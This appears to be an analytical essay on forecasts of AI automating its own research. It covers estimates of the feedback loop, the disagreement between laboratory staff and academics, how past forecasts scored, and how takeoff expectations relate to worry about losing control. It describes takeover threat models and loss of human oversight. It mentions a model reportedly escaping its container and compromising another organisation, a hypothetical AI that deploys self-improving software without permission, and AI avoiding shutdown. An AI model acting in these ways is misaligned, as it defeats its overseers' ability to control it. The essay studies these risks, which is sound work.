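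They then estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well short of 15%, and staff probably overestimated the gain, which would make the true figure even lower.

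Naam used the same model to reach his figure of 5 to 10 times, but the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that the feedback would sustain itself if its strength increased by a factor of less than two. The results probably differ because they put different numbers into the model, based on judgments such as how much to trust what staff report.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger. Anthropic's staff informally put their gain at twelvefold by November, three times the earlier figure. If the index rose by fewer than about seven points between the two estimates, and staff judged both gains correctly, the feedback would have passed the threshold. But research also depends on chips, so the gain to staff overstates the gain to research as a whole.

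Evidence about spending supports the opposite conclusion. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most went from about $1,000 of agent use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. The 15% threshold assumes that research effort triples each year. If effort is now growing much faster and software efficiency is not, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

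### Patel's answers to the sceptics

In November, Patel addressed whether AI can find enough improvements to outpace these costs. He argues that AI research rewards the kind of work AI already does well in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value one deep new theory more than solutions to hundreds of separate problems. AI companies mainly want methods that work, and AI can find those without a theory by trying thousands of combinations.

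His example is the transformer. Researchers already knew about "attention", its central technique, before the 2017 paper introduced the design. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier. If many such combinations remain undiscovered, automated researchers could find them quickly.

Patel answers the objection that AI can automate only narrow research by arguing that improvements in learning methods tend to spread. Researchers built the transformer to translate text, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. They developed the methods behind reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those methods now help in many other fields. So an AI that improved only a few measurable things could still make models better at much else.

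These answers make a burst of progress more plausible, but are weaker evidence that it would sustain itself. A million tireless researchers would use up the stock of overlooked combinations first. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose a training process has two stages that use equal resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that stage's resource use to zero, the whole process would become only twice as efficient, and the gains would then stop until AI learned to improve the other stage.

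Data may follow the same pattern. Patel thinks AI could take over filtering training text, but Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering is probably a one-time gain, since a company can remove the bad text only once. They think AI has more room to improve the tasks and examples used later in training. If learning methods are as general as Patel thinks, a spurt in one area could start a spurt in another. If the spurts came quickly enough, they would be hard to distinguish from an explosion.

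### Measurements that would narrow the range

The best test would increase research labour while keeping computing power for experiments fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Because hiring people for this would be expensive, companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

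Doubling labour, however, would reveal little about whether research has a top speed. In the table of values for ρ, doubling makes research 1.41 times as fast if there is no top speed and 1.38 times as fast if the top speed is below six, a difference no survey of managers could detect. With a hundred times the labour, research is 10 times as fast without a top speed and 3.9 times as fast with that limit. No company could hire a hundred times as many researchers for an experiment, but it could run a hundred times as many agents.

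A disappointing result could mean that the agents ran short of chips, or that they all had the same ideas. To tell these apart, a company could give another group a hundred times the agents and more chips. If the second group did much better, chips were the problem, but if it did no better, the agents were probably duplicating one another's work, as Lambert expects.

Ho and Whitfill propose testing whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, companies can learn from small experiments, and the more optimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two results is the better guide. The final check requires a training run at the largest scale, which only a few companies can afford. China's shortage of chips is a rougher natural experiment, but Chinese companies also learn from American models, so their progress doesn't show what a company could achieve alone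 with few chips.

The companies already have some of the necessary numbers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on running AI for its own research compared with what it spends on staff and experiments. They ask companies to publish how quickly their software efficiency is growing and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. With these figures, outsiders could recalculate the 9% and the 15% for each new model and see whether the gap was closing.

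## Why communities disagree, and whose forecasts have held up

Laboratory staff and academics read many of the same papers but expect very different futures. Each side usually explains this in ways that make the other look less reliable. Laboratory staff say that academics can't see the best models, while academics say that laboratory staff believe what their employers need investors to believe. We can partly test these explanations because they imply different things about who should change their mind and when.

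### What laboratory staff can see

Staff at a frontier laboratory can use models months before the public. One former laboratory researcher told Field and colleagues that the main difference was "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People inside the laboratories remembered what models could do two and four years earlier, as well as the old arguments for why progress would stop, which had turned out to be false.

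METR's visit to Anthropic roughly tested whether private evidence divides the groups. If it does, outsiders who see that evidence should move towards the insiders' view. METR's staff concluded that AI was probably causing most of the company's acceleration, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier after reading the redacted report. But METR already specialised in measuring AI progress, so the explanation would have had stronger support if a committed sceptic had seen the same evidence and changed their mind.

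A head start of several months also can't explain a gap of decades. If academics lacked only the newest models, they would reach the same conclusions a little later, when the public got models as good. The gap had already appeared in the interviews of August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. The four interviewees who had left a laboratory disagreed about whether there was a clear path to automated research. Anthropic and OpenAI had, as Mowshowitz complains, been describing their pace in public for months, and many outsiders had heard the claim and didn't believe it.

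### Who joins, and what companies need

Some interviewees from laboratories said that "deep believers" often leave universities for companies. Field adds that the companies attract them with enormous salaries and research budgets.

This kind of selection can produce a large gap even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers expect a takeoff, and 40% of them join a laboratory, compared with 10% of the other 700. The laboratories then have 120 believers among 190 staff, or 63%. Believers make up only 22% of the researchers who stay at universities.

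Selection doesn't show which group is right, since people may have joined early because they understood the evidence early. It also can't explain sudden changes of opinion, because companies don't replace their staff that fast. In September 2026, Lambert was trying to make sense of why so many OpenAI and Anthropic employees had revised their expectations within a few weeks.

Sceptical interviewees pointed to financial incentives, since investors reward laboratories for big promises while reviewers punish academics for them. A start-up founder said that many researchers at the companies care mainly about superintelligence, but their employers have to "raise another $20 billion every year". A company's announcement could therefore be partly a sales pitch even if the researchers behind it are sincere.

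The interviews give some evidence that laboratory staff believe their own forecasts. Field and colleagues kept participants anonymous, so staff had little to gain from impressing investors, yet they described much the same future in private as their companies do in public. More than a thousand laboratory employees also signed a statement in July 2026 that asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, which would be a strange request if they only wanted to sell more AI.

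A sceptic can reply that warning about a product's dangers also advertises its power. Lambert notes that "fear sells", and employees who own shares benefit when their company looks important. Field accepts that companies have every incentive to exaggerate, but concludes it is no longer safe to dismiss recursive self-improvement (RSI) as hype.

Academics have incentives too. A professor told Field and colleagues that people at universities take a lack of criticism as a sign that "you don't know enough". A reviewer who rejects a bold claim rarely faces consequences if it proves true years later.

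### What people can say at work

A PhD student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One laboratory researcher had the impression that academics couldn't discuss it without fear of losing funding. Another said that leaders at their company brought up these worries themselves and "encourage us to think about them".

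The discomfort extends beyond universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that talk of superhuman AI provokes an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction. He thought people should plan for superhuman AI even if the dates company leaders predicted were too early.

Fear of ridicule can't fully explain academics' scepticism, because they were more sceptical than laboratory staff even when they spoke anonymously. Its larger effect may be to discourage people from studying takeoff. Another PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it. If the student is right, researchers asked for a date in a survey will often give a first guess, which may be why their answers depend so much on how the question is worded.

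Academics can defend their caution by pointing to the field's history. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Someone who has watched several such dates pass has good reason to discount the next one. But in about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, and those forecasts look much more plausible now than they did then. Recursive self-improvement is also becoming a more respectable subject, and the ICLR conference hosted a workshop on it in 2026.

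Lambert also sees social pressure on the other side. He argues that the laboratories and the "frenetic, competitive culture" around them in San Francisco amplify any concern about AI. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already very anxious a year earlier, he says, so seeing thousands of agents work productively was bound to make them more anxious. Encouragement from leaders could discourage people from voicing doubts, much as ridicule could at a university, since an employee who finds the subject overblown may not want to tell a worried boss.

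Interviewees generally said that their colleagues shared their views. That could be because people conform, because like-minded people work together, or because colleagues see the same evidence. The first two seem to better explain the long-standing gap between communities, which existed before companies had much private evidence of AI speeding up research. Private evidence better explains why some people changed their minds so quickly in the autumn of 2026.

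### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasts that can now be checked are a more direct test of who understands AI progress. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

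| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
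| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

The worst forecast was for mathematics, where researchers who had all published at top conferences predicted the milestone about 28 years too late. Todd had given only a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

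Todd traces his forecasting errors to two mistakes. After AI began to improve faster in 2024, he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. Benchmarks usually follow a curve on which the progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% would later take it from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to expect a rise only to 12%.

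The errors in the table are correlated. Better models raise test scores, attract customers and prove theorems together, so anyone who underestimated the pace of AI progress would be wrong on most of these questions for the same reason. The forecasts do show that slow expectations were wrong, but they provide less evidence than the number of rows suggests. The last row shows that forecasters who expected the wider economy to look much the same were right, even though AI progressed faster than they had expected.

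Company leaders look worse on a stricter scorecard. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, and four of the five settled by September were wrong. Those four included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

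The two results differ partly because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as slightly optimistic. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, so at that one company Amodei was wrong about the date but nearly right about what would happen. The Ledger also picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful ones.

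A bigger test of company forecasts is almost due. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. As Redwood Research explains, this meant systems that at least match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Late 2026 was then about 20 months away. The slowest of the leaders' six-month predictions took three times as long as expected to come true. If this forecast did too, such systems would arrive in about March 2030. Company leaders could therefore be only "slightly too optimistic" on short forecasts and still be three years too early on this one.

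### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it makes so many numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable predictions for 2025 were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they had raised this to about 75%. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

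The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would run from December 2027 to July 2029, 32 to 51 months after publication. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. When Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030 at the 65% pace.

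The predictions behind the overall figure varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the scenario predicted that AI would improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. For the length of coding tasks, accuracy depends on which curve is treated as the prediction. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in the forecasters' original graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace their model implied.

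Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own forecasts. They probably weren't deliberately generous, since they reported unflattering results and chose a method that gave a lower overall score than the 75% they would have got by averaging the individual predictions. But people who have written a detailed scenario may still tend to see events as matching its descriptions, which are harder to grade than its numbers.

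Other people who took an early takeoff seriously also did fairly well on some questions, and they did not consistently overestimate progress. Epoch AI scored a survey about AI progress in 2025 whose respondents were mostly junior, expected powerful AI fairly soon and saw a high risk of catastrophe. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81%, but underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half.

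Forecasts of danger are harder to score. Lambert recalls that warnings about AI in 2023 and 2024 threatened the future of open-source models, and says the main risks did not appear when predicted. That is a fair reason to be wary of new timelines, but a capability can arrive on time while the expected harm comes late or not at all, because attackers are slow to use it or defenders prepare. Some dangers may only have been delayed. Field points out that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its container and compromised another organisation.

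### Outsiders who changed their minds

In the autumn of 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its expected date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). Sentinel, whose other subjects have included the war in Iran, doesn't build AI, so the incentives of AI companies can't easily explain the change.

A single date for a group can hide a lot of disagreement. Sentinel had earlier listed its forecasters' median dates as 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. If the group's date is the middle one, it could move to 2028 because three people chose dates two or three years earlier, while the other two still expected to wait a decade or more.

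Other forecasters outside the companies have moved in the same direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, while warning that these guesses were unstable. Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on one question about the length of software tasks AI can complete. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. All three dates may again be too late, since Todd's forecast of about six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October, and at recent rates eight hours would follow early in 2027.

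On the prediction website Metaculus, the expected date for "truly general AI" moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that forecasters are reacting too slowly, because anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next year should already have done so.

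Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that his median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing its scenario. By November 2025 he said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". A year later, he and his colleagues thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027. It would have been wrong to treat the move to 2030 as proof that the early forecasts were hype, and the move back to 2027 could mislead people in the same way.

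The revisions of autumn 2026 also aren't all independent evidence. Many of the people who changed their forecasts had read the same METR report and each other's work. If METR's estimate is wrong, they could all have revised their forecasts too much.

### Why a good record says little about a takeoff

Forecasters can predict benchmarks and revenue well by extending existing trends. A takeoff would require AI's own contribution to research to keep making the trend steeper. People who correctly extended the trend through 2026 were right not to expect a slowdown, but that doesn't show they know whether AI's contribution will be large enough for a takeoff.

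The hypothetical Mara and Ivo, for example, agree on nearly everything that has happened so far. Suppose the results of the past 18 months had a 60% chance of happening if Mara's view of AI is right, and a 50% chance if Ivo's is. Someone who had been undecided between the two should now favour Mara's view by only 55% to 45%. The same results might have had a 10% chance under the view of a third person, who expected AI to stall. Someone who had been undecided between that view and Mara's should now give the stall view only a one-in-seven chance. Todd's scoring therefore counts heavily against the view that progress was about to stop, but hardly at all against the view that AI will speed up research without a runaway takeoff.

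The forecasts most relevant to a takeoff have been among the least reliable. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI's speedup of AI research was behind the pace of their scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup. Nine months later, METR's report persuaded Lifland and colleagues, the forecasters who had thought hardest about this feedback, that AI was speeding up progress far more than their models had predicted.

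Mowshowitz adds that when growth is exponential, a small error about how fast it is accelerating can become a very large error about when something happens. Mowshowitz also thinks past mistakes matter less than what happens next. That is a good reason to keep planning after a bad forecast, but past mistakes still help us judge how wide the range of dates should be.

There is also no earlier takeoff to compare with. The book's website distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones, using the example of the physicist Leo Szilard. He was the first to see that nuclear chain reactions were possible and would matter, but even he couldn't have known exactly when someone would achieve one. People who correctly foresaw that AI would help build AI are in a similar position. Moravec and the AI researchers of 2024 were both trying to date something unprecedented. His date for AGI was too early, and theirs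 for a mathematical breakthrough was 28 years too late.

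## How expecting fast progress changes concern about losing control

Of the 25 researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues in 2025, 20 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen of the 25 expressed doubt about explosive growth, so at least 11 held both views. Expecting faster progress gives people reasons to worry more about losing control, but that worry and the expectation of explosive growth don't have to go together.

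### Why faster progress could make AI harder to control

The most common concern, raised in 18 of the interviews, was that automating AI research would amplify every other risk from AI. "It just speeds up other threat models," said a researcher at a nonprofit. On this view, someone who saw no danger in very capable AI would have no reason to fear getting it sooner.

In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people and institutions could adapt. If a country needs three years to write a law and bring it into force, then at today's pace the law will first apply to AI that is three years more advanced than when drafting began. If progress became ten times faster, AI would advance in those three years by as much as it would in thirty years at today's pace.

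Faster progress also leaves less time for alignment research, the work of making AI do what people intend. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous systems are eight years away and reliable alignment methods are six years away. If AI doubles the speed of both capabilities research and alignment research, the methods will still arrive first, after three years. But if it doubles the speed of capabilities research and makes alignment research only a quarter faster, the dangerous systems will arrive after four years and the methods after nearly five. Alignment research may well speed up less, because a computer can check whether a model predicts text better, but not whether it would still behave well if nobody could stop it.

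People may also leave the research process altogether. One laboratory researcher expected human time to stop limiting progress once models could judge their own answers. But the people whose time limits progress also check the research. If an experiment takes a week and a person needs a day to review it, the review is an eighth of the total time. If AI cuts the experiment to an hour, the same review is 96% of the total, and a company in a race will be tempted to skip it.

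Another laboratory researcher described how people might lose their understanding of AI models in stages. First, they would stop understanding how a model works. Then the model would stop reasoning in words they could read. Finally, it would achieve things it could not explain to them even if it tried its best, just as nobody could fully explain a language model to a ten-year-old.

The remaining mechanism is secrecy. By Field and colleagues' broadest count, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In 12 interviews, the reason given was that releasing such models would help competitors, and in ten, that a company short of chips would rather use its chips for its own research. One former laboratory researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work that would cost $1 million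 in researchers' salaries.

Participants who expected companies to keep their best models to themselves were more likely to worry about oversight and the lack of outside scrutiny. Fast progress makes the problem worse. If a company doubles its pace, withholding a model for six months leaves outsiders as far behind as withholding it for a year would have at the old pace.

Some worries about fast progress have little to do with losing control of AI. In six interviews, participants feared that whoever automated research first would gain a lead that nobody could close. A company could gain such a lead even with AI that obeyed it perfectly. In another six interviews, participants feared that people would lose their jobs or their importance.

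Expecting slower progress reassured some participants. One laboratory researcher objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected a gradual change that people could observe. Participants with little concern about automated research were mostly academics. They often gave the same reasons as people who doubted that progress would speed up so much, such as a shortage of computing power or data. In these interviews, expecting faster progress tended to go with greater concern, but 25 people are too few to show how strongly the two are related.

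### Separating the chance of a takeoff from the risk if one comes

People often express their concern as a number called P(doom), the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures for five people, from 46% for Paul Christiano to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These numbers are hard to compare because some people mean extinction, others mean a permanent loss of power, and many don't give a time limit. P(doom) also doesn't show whether someone is worried because they think a takeoff is likely or because they think one is likely to go badly.

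A simple calculation separates the two:

total risk = (chance of a takeoff × risk if it comes) + (chance of no takeoff × risk without it)

Suppose Mara sees a 60% chance of a takeoff before 2030. She thinks people have a 30% chance of losing control of AI if that takeoff happens, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Her overall estimate of the chance of losing control is therefore 18% (60% × 30%) plus 0.8% (40% × 2%), or 18.8%. The table shows how this total would change if she changed her mind about the takeoff, control, or both.

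| Chance of a takeoff | Risk if it comes | Risk without it | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 2% | 18.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.55% |

If Ivo persuaded her that a takeoff was unlikely, her estimate of the total risk would fall by about three quarters. If someone else persuaded her that people could control AI even during a takeoff, her estimate would fall by more than 95%, even though she would still expect the takeoff.

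The table also shows why the same news can alarm one person and hardly affect another, even when both reason correctly from what they already believe. Raising the chance of a takeoff from 10% to 60% adds 14 percentage points to the total for someone who thinks a takeoff would be very dangerous, but only a quarter of a point for someone who thinks people would almost certainly stay in control.

The calculation works only if all its numbers cover the same period. Someone who moves their expected date for a takeoff from 2045 to 2027 should greatly raise their estimate of the risk of losing control by 2030. Their estimate for 2100 may hardly change, because they already thought a takeoff this century was likely, unless they think an early takeoff is more dangerous than a late one. Suppose they put the chance of a takeoff this century at 90% either way, but think that having less time to prepare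 raises the risk of losing control during a takeoff from 20% to 30%. Their estimate of the total risk then rises from about 18% to 27%.

In November 2026, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if developers didn't slow down, and the risk of a takeover in that year at well above 10% if they also took no precautions. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply a takeover risk of more than 30% once superintelligence exists. If that risk were 1% instead, the chance of a takeover within the year would be about 0.3%, even with the same timeline. His alarm therefore depends as much on his view of control as on his timeline.

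Nobody can measure the risk that would follow a takeoff, because none has happened. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, so a single probability is not always the best way to describe it. For example, if a die has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Similarly, if Mara knew only that the risk after a takeoff was between 5% and 50%, her estimate of the total risk would range from 3.8% to 30.8%.

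### What surveys show about dates and concern

Large surveys usually report dates and risks as separate averages, so they don't show whether the people who expect AI soonest are also the most worried. The averages don't always move together. In both 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% both times, even though the combined forecast for when high-level machine intelligence would arrive moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys.

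That result is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers who already expected such machines this century had little reason to change their estimate of the eventual risk. Many people also choose 5% to mean "unlikely but serious", so a moderate rise in concern might not change the median.

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), looked more closely at what worried and unworried experts believe. Its 111 respondents had training or experience in machine learning, and about two thirds were academics. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% responded. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

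The experts' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off if it misbehaved, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. These outlooks mostly concern the risk that very capable AI would pose, not when it will arrive.

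The table shows how many respondents agreed with four of the survey's statements, and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
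| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Safety researchers were the least likely to dismiss AGI as remote and the least likely to think that people overstate the risks. Among the other two groups, academics were more likely than people in industry to consider AGI remote, but less likely to call the risks overstated. The differences are small, and industry made up only 16% of the sample, but they don't suggest that people outside AI safety worry more when they expect AGI sooner.

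Some experts were concerned about catastrophes even though they thought AGI was far away. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with this and also said that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophes caused by less advanced AI.

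Field's survey asked when respondents would like someone to build AGI, not when they expected it. Those who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people could always turn AI off, with an average answer of 3.4, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. It makes sense to want AGI sooner if you think people can control it.

People who knew more about ideas from AI safety also tended to be more concerned. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. People who knew this idea better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Another is scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors. Among people who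 knew about it, 15% thought that people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, rather than from disagreeing with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship. These few people knew the ideas and were worried, so they could account for much of the correlation between familiarity and concern.

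In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 people the same questions before and after a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. In the talk, Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that superhuman AI would threaten everyone. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same risk estimates as people who hardly knew them.

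The 13-minute talk was followed by a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and then by questions. Afterwards, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent loss of power had risen from about 50% to about 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from broad ranges, and the average rose by only six points. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

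Hearing an argument can therefore raise people's concern within about an hour, without new evidence that AI is progressing faster. Kestin and Soares didn't measure timelines, so some listeners may also have begun to expect AI sooner. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and its estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% median among AI researchers. Some may have given a higher estimate afterward because they had just heard the speaker argue for one.

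### What happened when worried and sceptical forecasters compared notes

The Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement more directly in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read, debated and tried to find events that would change one another's minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

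Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is a narrower outcome than loss of control, which people could survive. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

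Like Mara and Ivo, the sceptics and the concerned participants agreed that powerful AI was coming but disagreed about how fast it would change the world. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

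This 405-year gap suggests that expected speed matters a great deal. The groups' forecasts were also much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including large falls in population and very low wellbeing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms in that period, and the sceptics gave 30%. Many sceptics expected serious trouble only after this century.

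Another part of the study suggests that expected speed explains very little. Participants had to imagine that by 2030 an AI had, without being asked, written software that was better at writing AI software and deployed it without permission. The table shows the median answers.

| Group | Chance of this happening by 2030 | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
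| Concerned | 10% | 30% | 20.7% |
| Sceptical | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |

If the sceptics accepted the concerned group's 10% chance and changed nothing else, their estimate of the total risk would rise from about 0.10% to 0.11%. If they instead kept their 2% chance but accepted the concerned group's two risk estimates, the estimate would rise to about 21%. On this question, nearly all the disagreement is about how dangerous the AI would be.

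Combining medians this way gives only an approximate result, and participants spent at most ten minutes on each estimate. An AI improving its own software also isn't a takeoff. A sceptic could imagine this happening in 2029 and still expect the next improvements to take decades, which would keep the risk low. The two results are compatible if the sceptics doubted that self-improving AI would change the world quickly.

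Participants disagreed about whether fast change would be a bad sign. When asked to suppose that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 raised their estimate of the risk, eight lowered it and four left it unchanged. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered it. Some forecasters reasoned that the economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control powerful AI.

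Progress can also reduce concern by making people take the danger seriously. During the project, which began just after OpenAI released GPT-4, six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to the risks.

The Institute concluded that three disagreements mattered besides timing: how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. No event that the participants could expect to observe by 2030 would do much to settle their disagreements. One of the best candidates, a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, would on average close only about 5% of the gap.

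### Fast or slow, worried or unworried

Expecting fast progress doesn't always go with concern about losing control, and well-known people hold each of the four possible combinations of views. The table counts someone as expecting fast progress if they think AI will match or surpass people within a few years.

| | Worried about losing control | Mostly unworried |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects fast progress** | Daniel Kokotajlo | Ray Kurzweil |
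| **Expects slower progress** | Huang Tiejun | Arvind Narayanan |

Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that he wrote of feeling fear, sadness and anger when he shared the new forecast.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, accepts that the technology has dangers but expects people to merge with it and benefit enormously. He and Kokotajlo disagree much more about how AI will affect people than about when it will be capable enough to do so.

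Huang expects AGI in about 2045, but he still signed the 2023 letter that called for a pause. Someone with his timeline can worry because controlling AI is a hard problem that may take more than 20 years to solve, or because people are already giving AI responsibilities that they will find hard to take back.

Narayanan is unworried partly because he expects slow change. Strong evidence of a takeoff should therefore worry him more than it would worry Kurzweil, who has expected very fast progress all along.

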